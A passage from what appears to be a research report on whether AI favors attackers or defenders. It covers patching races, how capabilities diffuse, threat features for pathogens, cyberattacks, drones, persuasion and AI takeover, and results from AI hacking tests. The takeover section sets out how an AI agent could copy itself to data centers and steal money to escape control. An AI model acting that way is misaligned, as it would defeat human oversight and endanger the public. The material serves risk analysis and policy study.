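Repairing software takes time too. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model the race between attacker and defender over each flaw. Both have to find the flaw first. The attacker then has to build an exploit (a program that uses the flaw) and strike, while the defender has to write, test and release a patch and wait for users to install it. Releasing the patch also helps the attacker, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw and then exploit it on any machine that still runs the old one.

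In their model, each side attempts one step per round, and its chance of success depends on its AI. If each search, exploit, patch and test has a 50% chance of success per round, the attacker needs four rounds on average to prepare an exploit, and the defender needs seven to release a patch. If AI made every step certain, these times would fall to two and four rounds. The attacker would still finish first, and users would still need to install the patch after its release.

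Slow repair can remove the defender's later advantage. Suppose, in the ten-flaw example, that both sides find 99% of the flaws but the defender has repaired only 90% of those it found by the time of the attack. The attacker's chance of success is then 68%, compared with 9.5% if the defender had repaired them all. If the defender repairs fewer than half of the flaws it finds in time, every improvement in the search tools both sides use makes a successful attack more likely.

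Delay is worse if attackers copy one another. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a flaw that attracts new attackers at a rate that depends on how many are already using it. The expected number of attacks stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both the discovery of flaws and their repair. For example, if defenders close half of the open flaws each week while the number of attackers on each remaining flaw triples, the expected number of active attackers grows by 50% a week, even though open flaws are becoming rare.

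A company such as Mozilla controls its own code and can send updates to its users, but operators of energy and transport systems often depend on older equipment that is difficult to patch. The same advance in finding software flaws could therefore make browsers safer and power stations less safe, at least until the stations' owners replace or isolate the equipment.

### Who gets a capability first

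The calculations so far gave both sides the same tools at the same time. In practice, the developers with the most money usually get a new AI capability first. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown studied what happens as better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of training an AI model. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As costs fall, more people can afford a given level of performance, which they call the access effect. But every budget, including the largest, also buys better performance than before, which they call the performance effect.

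So a large company is likely to discover a dangerous capability first. Smaller companies reach it later, and eventually individuals do, but by then the large company may have a much better model. It could use this lead for defense, for example by finding and repairing flaws before weaker models can find them. In the ten-flaw example, if both sides find half of the flaws, the attacker has a 94% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. If the defender finds 90% while the attacker still finds half, the chance falls to 40%. If the attacker also reaches 90%, it rises to 61%, unless the defender has improved again.

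Landolt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In their model, releasing a system to both sides at once does not help defenders and can hurt them, but giving it to defenders first helps. The company has to weigh this benefit against the revenue it loses by delaying a general release. Their estimates of what each side could do with new AI came from a panel of language models standing in for human experts, so the finding that defenders benefit from going first is more reliable than any specific number of weeks for the delay. Mozilla's work on Firefox is consistent with this finding, because Mozilla had the new model before the public did.

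A lead is worth less near a performance ceiling, the point beyond which a better model is not much more useful for a task. For example, programs that read handwritten digits were more than 99% accurate in the early 2000s. Further progress on such a task hardly helps the leaders, and everyone else can catch up. Pilz and colleagues argue that the offense-defense balance may then be especially decisive, because defenders can no longer count on having a better model than the attacker. Defenders may still be able to run more copies of their model, or run them faster.

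Whether a performance ceiling helps defenders depends on which side's task reaches it. If a defender has found and repaired every flaw in a program, an attacker gains nothing from a better tool for finding flaws. But Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable model of proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a somewhat weaker model. In that case, being a generation ahead gives the defender little protection, because finding the cure takes a more capable model than developing the agent did. The lead can also disappear suddenly if a developer publishes its model's parameters or thieves steal them.

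### Using the adaptation period

The adaptation period is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls it an "adaptation buffer" and argues that governments should concentrate on using it well. She was replying to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm away from malicious people by controlling chips, using technical safeguards and protecting models from theft.

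Toner accepts that the danger is real, but she thinks trying to prevent access indefinitely would fail. A policy aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more people every year as the cost falls, whereas a policy aimed at the most advanced systems can focus on the few developers that can afford them. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later. Enforcement would therefore become more intrusive and less effective. She compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, until the authorities had to watch anyone with enough soil.

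She wants governments to use the time to strengthen defenses, with or without AI. They could help infrastructure operators change their security practices, get new defensive software into wide use and plan for recovery from a major attack. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already proposed this kind of adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define it as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion, and present it as a complement to controls on AI.

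Toner sees two ways to gain time. Developers can delay the release of openly available models, and researchers can get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities, so that preparation starts before a capability appears. The adaptation period only helps if preparation can be finished within it, and the lengths of both can vary widely between pathways. Two years may be plenty of time to patch a browser but too little to replace a national grid's control systems.

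Toner acknowledges that the approach could fail. Someone may find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the adaptation period without warning. Several threats may also arrive within a few years and require the same officials and money. She doesn't extend the argument to takeover by AI systems, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Adaptation is also difficult in that case because a system that escapes its developer's control could be dangerous on the day it first appears, before anyone else has access to it.

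Tuncdogan is more optimistic about software. He compares the new AI models to hacking tools such as Metasploit that became widely available in the 2000s. Attackers used those tools, but serious defenders also added them to their security testing, and human skill remained important. He expects the greatest danger during the transition, after which competition will move to things that AI does not yet do well. Whether the comparison holds depends on how many defenders adopt the new AI tools, and how quickly.

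### Whether defenders can use AI as freely

In September 2026, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He reasoned that an attacker's AI agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works or when malware contacts its operator, and automated systems handle such signals well. Defenders often have no comparable way to tell whether a measure has worked.

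Defenders also act on the live systems they are trying to protect. A failed attack may do the attacker little harm, but a faulty patch can cut employees off from their network, and a badly written firewall rule can stop a business from operating. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it. An attacker can automate more of these decisions.

His claim is about the present and near future. He thinks organizations can start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarize threat reports for human analysts, and his agency is building its own automated defense. His claim is more a forecast than an observation, since Martin notes that attacks had not yet risen to match the record rate of patching. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, had sounded more hopeful in April. TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security*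 reports his view that the new tools could benefit defense overall with proper safeguards.

Attackers also face constraints. In Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that an AI agent that scans the wrong target or leaves evidence behind can get its operator arrested. An engineer whose AI breaks a company's network may face discipline or a lawsuit, but usually not prison. Krell thinks companies could save time by approving certain low-risk, reversible actions in advance. His firm has a commercial interest in AI security. The threat of arrest also restrains criminals more than state hackers.

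Another reply to Chismon is that defenders can observe their own networks, an advantage on Lohn's list, so they should know them better than an intruder does. They can also attack their own software before releasing it, when a mistake does little harm to the business. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* notes that the NCSC itself recommends this kind of testing. Such testing gives defenders the clear signal that Chismon finds missing elsewhere, because a test exploit either works or doesn't. The UK government has used AI this way in pilot programs, which TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* credits with helping to find and patch flaws across government systems.

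This reply is convincing about finding flaws but less so about changing a system in use, which is where Chismon sees the problem. It also depends on defenders knowing their networks. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns that AI cannot make up for unpatched systems or an organization's poor view of its own equipment. Chismon wants researchers to find out whether AI could use traffic logs to prove that an organization knows every route by which clients connect to it. If AI could do that reliably, defenders could safely automate more of their work.

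## What favors attackers or defenders in each kind of threat

For most of the catastrophes people fear from AI, nobody knows what attackers and defenders would have to spend, so nobody can calculate a cost ratio. Analysts can still compare features that usually help one side. For example, harm that spreads on its own helps the attacker, while a weakness that can be permanently repaired helps the defender. These features apply to both a virus and an attack on a power station, although the costs of the two have little in common. The resulting ratings are judgments that can depend on which features analysts include and how heavily they weigh each one.

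### Checklists for research and for AI systems

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) provides a checklist for assessing whether publishing a piece of research does more to promote its misuse or to prevent it. This question became pressing in AI in 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find once the software's maker has had time to fix them. They said attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University tried to prove the first point by building and releasing their own version of GPT-2.

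Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether these arguments hold outside software. They consider whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication makes the biggest difference to people who can apply a discovery but could not have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same two questions about defenders, and also how many people will look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

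Software flaws do well on this checklist because a patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches many users automatically. Locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher showed that someone with an ordinary key to a large building could work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Nuclear engineering does even worse, because publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities without helping anyone build better bunkers.

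Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that for a significant fraction of AI research, publication makes misuse worse on balance, and that this happens more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits, which are harder to change than code.

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, made a broader checklist of six elements that influence whether an AI system does more for attackers or for defenders:

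- Raw capability potential is the range of tasks a system can do and how well it does them.
- Accessibility and control concern who can use the system and how complex their interactions with it can be.
- Adaptability is how easily people can modify the system or transfer its abilities to another one.
- Proliferation, diffusion and release methods include the developer's control over distribution and the ease of building the system into other products.
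- Safeguards and mitigations include technical limits on what the system will produce, as well as monitoring of its use.
- Sociotechnical context includes geopolitical stability and the strength of regulation.

Corsi and colleagues apply the list to disinformation and find that several elements help both sides. A model with broad knowledge can write false stories for more audiences, but it can also help detect them. If people can modify the model, propagandists can remove its filters and defenders can update their detectors as tactics change. The paper does not add these effects up, and it leaves measurable indicators to future work. It does identify possible bottlenecks, such as tight control of access, which limits the harm that even a very capable system can do but also limits its use for defense.

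Most of the six elements describe an AI system and its release, and the same system may be relevant to several pathways. Corsi and colleagues accept that a system can favor attackers in one area and defenders in another. An analyst has to look at the threats themselves to explain why.

### Six features of a threat

When harm spreads by itself, the attacker needs only enough resources to start it. How much this helps the attacker depends on how long defenders take to make and distribute a countermeasure. Suppose an outbreak begins with 100 cases, doubles every week and meets no resistance. It reaches about 100,000 cases after ten weeks and about 105 million after twenty, so delaying a vaccine from week ten to week twenty makes the outbreak about a thousand times as large. If cases doubled only every four weeks, there would be 3,200 after twenty weeks. Delay does less damage when the harm does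 not spread, because the attacker needs more resources for each new target.

Defenders can fix some weaknesses, such as faulty code, but not others. People cannot avoid breathing air that may carry a pathogen, and they would not want to stop trusting familiar voices, even though AI can imitate them. A fix that works at one site may also have to reach thousands of others, which makes defense harder. Defenders may be able to deter an attack without fixing anything if they can identify the likely attackers and make them fear retaliation. Victims can recover from some kinds of damage, such as lost data if they kept copies, but not from others.

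The table applies these six features to the five main pathways. The last row is an overall judgment about present conditions.

| Feature | Engineered pathogen | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Autonomous weapons | Mass persuasion | Takeover by an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the harm spread by itself? | Yes | Sometimes, as with worms | No, except through escalation | Partly, when people pass messages on | Possibly, if the system copies itself |
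| How fast can defenders make and distribute a countermeasure? | Slowly for vaccines, but they can store equipment in advance | In weeks for modern software, in years for old equipment | Slowly, because they need hardware | Slowly, except on large platforms | Unknown |
| Does the weakness have a repair? | Only in part | Usually, flaw by flaw | Only in part | Rarely | Unknown |
| How many targets need cover? | Whole populations | Every critical operator | Many sites, each from many directions | The whole public | Any system the AI could use |
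| Can defenders identify and deter attackers? | Some states, but few lone attackers | Some states, but fewer criminals | Mostly states | Often not | Probably not |
| Can victims undo the damage? | No, for deaths | Mostly, unless equipment burns out or people die | No, for deaths | Partly | Perhaps never |
| Which side has the advantage? | Attackers, unless broad defenses are in place | Depends on the operator | Depends on the attacker and the site | Unclear | The AI system, if it is capable enough |

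### The dispute over engineered pathogens

Many writers think attackers have the advantage in biology. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a small release can become a worldwide outbreak because pathogens replicate, while cures take a long time to develop and many viruses still have none. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) adds that it is harder to repair life than to break it. Treatments, unlike weapons, have to be safe, and defenders must be ready for any of the many pathogens an attacker could choose. Pilz and colleagues call biotechnology particularly offense-dominant. *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (Aveggio et al., 2025), a study for RAND, suggests that offense currently has the advantage and that AI may increase it.

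Deterrence helps only against some attackers. A state may fear that a disease it released would spread to its own people, but a group that welcomes mass death may not. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with sarin, a chemical weapon, in the Tokyo subway in 1995. They worry that AI could help a similar group do far more damage.

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, citing Mouton and colleagues, puts the cost of developing a new virus at about $100,000 and the cost of creating a vaccine against it at more than $1 billion. The implied ratio of 1:10,000 isn't a cost ratio in the usual sense, because the defender pays for the vaccine after the attack. The cost of an attempt is also hard to interpret without knowing its chance of success. The paper stresses that biological weapons still require extensive practical skill, and cites an estimate that in 2022 about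 30,000 people worldwide could follow even basic protocols for assembling a virus.

The case for defense starts with physical countermeasures to airborne pathogens. Filters and ventilation remove particles from the air in a room, and respirators keep their wearers from inhaling them, whatever pathogen the particles carry. Defenders who have this equipment can protect people before anyone has identified the pathogen or found a cure. Filters also do not have to pass the safety tests required of drugs.

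Such defenses can stop an outbreak without being perfect. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once the defenses prevent more than two thirds of infections. Suppose clean air prevents half of them and respirators prevent half of the rest. Each case then leads to 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 new cases, and the outbreak dies out. If both measures are only half as effective, for example because they reach half of the places that need them, each case leads to 3 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 1.7 new cases, and the outbreak keeps growing. Even so, a single case would lead to about 14 cases in the fifth round of infection instead of 243, which would give vaccine developers more time. The example assumes that the two measures work independently and that people do not become less careful because of them.

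The main practical difficulty with protective equipment is getting it to enough people in time. In June 2020, Sheets, Shaw and colleagues reported in *An apparatus for nondestructive and rapid comparison of mask approaches* that supply chains for masks, respirators and filter materials were under immense strain and lacked central coordination. They built a testing device from off-the-shelf sensors so that hospitals and universities could check uncertified masks for breathability, filtration and fit. A country that waits until an outbreak begins to buy respirators may therefore have too few and not know which ones work.

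Countries may also spend too little on defenses in advance. *Challenges in cybersecurity* (2021) describes both public health and cyber defenses as impure public goods, which protect other people as well as the buyer. For example, vaccinating one employee reduces the risk to the rest of the office. Buyers who consider only their own benefit will therefore spend less than would be best for everyone. When defenses succeed, people also complain that too much was spent on them, because the disaster never happened.

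Attackers probably have the advantage in biology today, since most buildings and households lack protection against airborne pathogens. The case for defense depends on what a country could install before an attack. It applies only to pathogens that spread through the air, and nobody has yet tested it on a national scale. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* warns against assuming that the measures that worked against COVID-19 would work against every microbe. AI might speed up the design of better filters and vaccines, but factories would still have to make them and workers would have to install or deliver them.

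### Infrastructure and autonomous weapons

Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers also have the advantage against critical infrastructure, mainly because of what they call patch lag. Software there can go unpatched for years or even decades because the operator can't interrupt service, the developer has gone out of business, or other equipment works only with the old version. They make an exception for frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser.

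Much cyber damage is reversible. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike led airlines to stop flights, hospitals to cancel surgery and banks to stop processing payments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts the damage at more than $5 billion, but the affected services recovered. An attack that burned out electrical transformers would be much harder to undo because replacing them can take years, according to Hendrycks and colleagues.

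Deterrence may already be preventing some cyberattacks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites claims that Chinese state hackers have gained positions inside critical American infrastructure, and suggests that in such cases the attacker's restraint prevents disaster. Fear of retaliation may explain a state's restraint, but it would have less effect on a criminal group that expects to stay anonymous. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could make attacks harder to trace, which would weaken deterrence further.

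Someone has to build each autonomous weapon, unlike pathogens and computer worms, which can copy themselves. An attacker who wants to strike ten times as many places needs roughly ten times as many drones. This limits small groups more than states. The US military's Replicator program aimed to field thousands of autonomous drones by 2025 at a fraction of the cost of traditional aircraft. Military planners hope coordinated swarms will overwhelm defenses by their numbers.

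Autonomy also makes jamming less effective. Defenders can jam the radio link that a remotely controlled drone depends on, but a drone that chooses its own targets can keep going without it. Physical sites are hard to protect whether or not the drones are autonomous, because a drone can strike many points on a site and approach each one from many directions. In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe observed that drones had disrupted airports and attacked oil facilities, and that no cheap, effective defense existed.

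Defenders can use AI too, perhaps in the wall of drones that Garfinkel and Dafoe considered. In simulated dogfights organized by DARPA, a US military research agency, an AI system consistently beat an experienced F-16 pilot with maneuvers too fast and precise for him to counter. Either side could use such a system, so the results do not show whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

Autonomous weapons could also cause harm that spreads if two countries' automated forces reacted to each other faster than people could intervene. *The AI Risk Spectrum* compares this danger to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped drive some share prices down to one cent within minutes. The prices soon rebounded, but nobody could undo a missile exchange. In this case, better weapons on both sides could increase the danger even if neither side gained an advantage.

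### Persuasion and takeover

Mass persuasion exploits habits that people have good reason to keep. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People could protect themselves if they stopped trusting voices, but they would lose a useful way to recognize each other. Warning the public that any text may be fake could similarly make people distrust true information.

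Automated detection would let people keep their habits, but attackers can train their systems to evade it. The researchers who built Grover, a model that generates fake news, found that articles that got past a detector stayed harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them. A detector for telephone calls would also have to monitor private conversations, and would sometimes flag genuine ones. Defenders are better placed where messages pass through a few large platforms, which have their own AI researchers and can apply a solution centrally.

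A false story also has weaknesses that a virus does not, because people may ignore it, hear the other side or change their minds later. It is unclear whether AI will help people more in spreading false claims or in checking them, and any rating of the balance depends heavily on the answer. People may not even agree on who the defender is. In an election, each party may believe that the other is manipulating the public and see its own campaign as the defense.

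For takeover, Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways people could lose control of AI. Someone could release a capable AI agent without safeguards, and it might copy itself to scattered data centers and steal money to pay for larger projects. AI systems that do AI research could improve so fast that safeguards fall behind. To keep up with competitors, people could also hand AI one decision after another until switching the systems off would be too disruptive.

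In the first two cases, most of the features favor the AI system, provided it is as capable as Hendrycks and colleagues assume. It could spread by copying itself and might have no territory or population for defenders to threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people who lost control of such a system could not return to a safer arrangement. A hostile AI could also ignore laws that a defensive one would have to obey. But defenders would start with most of the world's computers and money and could count on help from the authorities. These ratings are less certain than those for pathogens because no AI takeover has occurred.

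Gradual dependence on AI does not fit the method well, because it involves no attack. Each company or army that hands another decision to AI may be acting sensibly, given what its rivals are doing. The number of targets and the speed of a countermeasure matter little if nobody sees a threat to stop.

### How two raters can reach opposite verdicts

Two careful raters can agree on the score for every feature of a pathway and still disagree about the pathway overall. Suppose they score the features of a cyberattack on infrastructure from −2, a strong advantage for attackers, to +2, a strong advantage for defenders. They agree on the scores below, but the first rater weights all features equally. The second is worried about an attack next year, so she doubles the weight of the speed of countermeasures and the number of targets.

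| Feature | Agreed score | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Speed of countermeasures | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Possibility of repair | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Number of targets | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Deterrence | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Recovery from damage | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | +1 | −1 |

The first rater would say that defenders have the advantage, and the second that attackers do. The scores are invented, but neither set of weights is unreasonable. Adding up the scores also assumes that strength in one feature can make up for weakness in another, which is often false. A perfect patch does not protect a water company that cannot install it. Similarly, the ten-week delay in the outbreak example mattered far more with cases doubling every week than it would have with slower growth.

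Raters also disagree about the scores. Shevlane and Dafoe treat software as the easy case because patches are quick, while Hendrycks and colleagues cite slow patching as a main reason infrastructure is vulnerable. Both can be accurate, because patching is quick for websites and ordinary applications but slow for old control systems. A rater who gives "cyberattack" a single score has to choose one of these cases or take an average that describes neither.

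Omissions can also change the result. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) reviews a 2023 paper on biological risk by Gopal and colleagues. The review accepts that they identified the threat clearly but criticizes them for not mentioning existing defenses, such as controls on buying raw materials. They proposed legal liability and insurance as remedies without evidence that these would work, especially against well-resourced attackers. They also did not consider how much of the same help attackers can already get from the internet. A rater who filled these gaps might still conclude that attackers have the advantage, but probably a smaller one.

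The choice of weights matters less when the features agree, and if every feature favors attackers, any set of positive weights gives the same verdict. Engineered pathogens come close to this when vaccines are the main defense, because the disease spreads by itself, the response is slow, whole populations need protection and deaths are irreversible. A rater could reach the opposite verdict only by showing that clean air and respirators would be in place before an outbreak, which would change the scores. Governments can check that by counting and testing the equipment, but they can't test how much weight reversibility deserves compared with deterrence.

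## What tests and incidents reveal about each side

Tests of AI systems can replace some of a rater's guesses with measurements. Most of them measure what a system can do, while a balance compares what attackers and defenders each get for their effort. In terms of Garfinkel and Dafoe's contest success function, F(A,D), a test without a defender measures an attacker's success when the defender's investment, D, is close to zero. It doesn't measure how quickly success falls as D grows. Suppose AI agents break into an unprotected office network and an unprotected power station in 60% of attempts. If $10,000 of protection cuts their success rate to 1% at the office but only to 55% at the power station, the two targets have very different balances despite identical test results.

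### Attacks on undefended networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, uses simulated networks called cyber ranges to test whether an AI agent can carry out a long attack on its own. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, the model Mozilla used on Firefox, was the first to complete this range. A second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. A newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported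 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in two of ten runs, and AISI later gave the figure as three.

| Model | Complete runs of "The Last Ones" | Complete runs of "Cooling Tower" | Active defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 (16 of 32 steps on average) | None | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) | None | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | None reported | None |
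| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | None |

The agents faced no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. They also started with access to the network, which lacked common defensive software. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, and it plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Ten runs are also too few to rank similar models. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 11% to 60%, so the results do not show that the first version of Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5.

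Agents got further when they used more computing, up to AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Drew Breunig, in comments that Willison (2026) shared on his blog, argued from this that to secure a system, defenders must spend more on discovering ways to exploit it than attackers will spend on exploiting them. AISI's results cannot support the implied cost ratio of about 1:1, because AISI varied only the attacker's spending. Defenders might be able to spend less than attackers, since a repaired flaw stays closed to every later attacker, or they might have to spend more if repairs are slow.

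AISI also estimates the longest task a model can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. With a tight limit on computing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure that model's limit.

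These results are more informative about the adaptation period than about the balance. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within about a month, and Axios concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts how skeptics used the same comparison to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated its model's danger. AISI separately found that two models anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months. An operator that needs a year to replace old equipment could not finish within either gap.

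### Tests with a defender

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, set AI agents against each other in 23 matches. Each team had an attacking agent, a defending agent and a vulnerable machine identical to the other team's. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes. This produced 46 attacks and 46 defenses, with these results:

| Measure of success | Share of the 46 |
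|---|---|
| The attacker got into the other team's machine | 28.3% |
| The defender repaired at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| The defender repaired a flaw and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| The defender did both, and no intruder got in | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers if repairing one flaw counts as success. Under the stricter definitions, the difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was small, so this does not show that the two sides were equal. When defenders also had to keep services running, the results were compatible with anything from a 22-point lead for attackers to a 14-point lead for defenders. Counting every machine that attackers failed to enter as a successful defense would make defenders look better than any definition in the table does. Attackers got into 28.3% of the machines, so defenders would score 71.7%, including some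 machines where they had repaired nothing.

Teams won only three of the eleven decisive matches by capturing the other side's planted data, and won the other eight by keeping their own services running better than their opponents did. Defending agents often caused their own outages by changing settings unrelated to any flaw. Chismon described this danger when he argued that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can.

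In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks with and without a defending agent. With no defender, the attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, captured 20 of 30 pieces of data planted on a network of 30 machines. A defending agent on a single machine made almost no difference, because the attacker could use other machines with the same weakness, much like Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of a wall across half a border. A defending agent that controlled all 30 machines stopped the attacker from capturing any data and cost $1.31 to run.

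But the defending agent did this by blocking so much network traffic that no server could be reached. A hospital that protected itself this way would have to stop using its own computers. Balassone and colleagues would have counted this as a failure because the services did not stay available.

Defenders also did well in two professional training exercises, where they had a 30-minute head start, maps of the network and administrators' passwords. In one exercise, the attacker took over all 16 machines when there was no defender, but none when there was one. In the other, which simulated a company's network, the defender reduced the number of captured machines by 45%. A smaller AI model, which was almost useless as an attacker, matched Opus 4.6 as a defender in several tests. In the company exercise, however, it locked itself out and lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defense. Alias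 Robotics, which develops the software behind the agents, took part in this study and the earlier one.

These experiments suggest that tests on undefended networks overstate what AI attackers could do against an alert defender. The experiments may also overstate what the defender could do, since real organizations rarely know when an attack will start and cannot switch off their services. *AgentCyberRange (2026)*, a set of tests that includes defenses on individual machines, produced more mixed results. AI systems exploited real flaws and sometimes got past those defenses, but their performance varied greatly from run to run, they struggled with long attacks, and they left warning signs that a defender could notice.

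### Flaws found and repaired

Evidence about defense usually comes from tests without an attacker. In 2025, DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition between automated systems that look for software flaws and write patches. Balassone and colleagues cite it as a demonstration of automated patching. The competition did not test whether organizations would install the patches before an attacker exploited the flaws.

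More recently, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that it found in a real product, Firefox, using a frontier model. What this means for the balance depends on how many flaws remain, which the number of fixes doesn't show. Mozilla found about 90% of the flaws if Firefox had 300 to begin with, but only about 9% if it had 3,000. In the software model described earlier, an equal improvement in both sides' search tools would help defenders in the first case and attackers in the second.

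Repairing code is only one of the three defensive uses of AI that AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes. The others are detecting and investigating threats, and responding to them automatically. Evidence that these other uses work often comes from companies that sell the tools. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, gives the example of SentinelOne, which says its automated platform identified and contained an attack that exploited a previously unknown flaw. One successful defense does not show how often the platform fails.

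### Help for novices in a laboratory

In biology, researchers have tried to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly chosen to have access to leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that model parts of the process of making a virus.

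Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the trial's main outcome. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial could not rule out that AI cut the success rate by about three quarters or that it multiplied the rate by 2.6.

The interval is so wide because few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They later combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. More people in the AI group also reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. AI probably gave modest help. Both groups named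 YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

Several features of the trial limit what it shows about a real attacker. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may be more useful, especially to people who have learned to use them well. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. On the other hand, the models ran without their safety classifiers, and the laboratory supplied materials and equipment that an attacker would have to obtain. Participants completed the tasks separately, not as one continuous project.

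The trial included no defenders to check purchases for suspicious patterns, look for an outbreak or distribute respirators, and it did not measure whether AI helps people develop vaccines. Even a precise figure for uplift would therefore not be enough to determine the offense-defense balance. If AI raised a novice's chance of success from 5% to 7%, the extra danger would depend on how many people tried and how well society could contain the result.

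AI companies have had to act despite this uncertainty. Several released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Safeguards are harder to maintain on a model that anyone can download and modify. AISI reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data of protein models was effective, but that users might undo the protection with further training.

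### Persuasion without an opponent

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a person, and then rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

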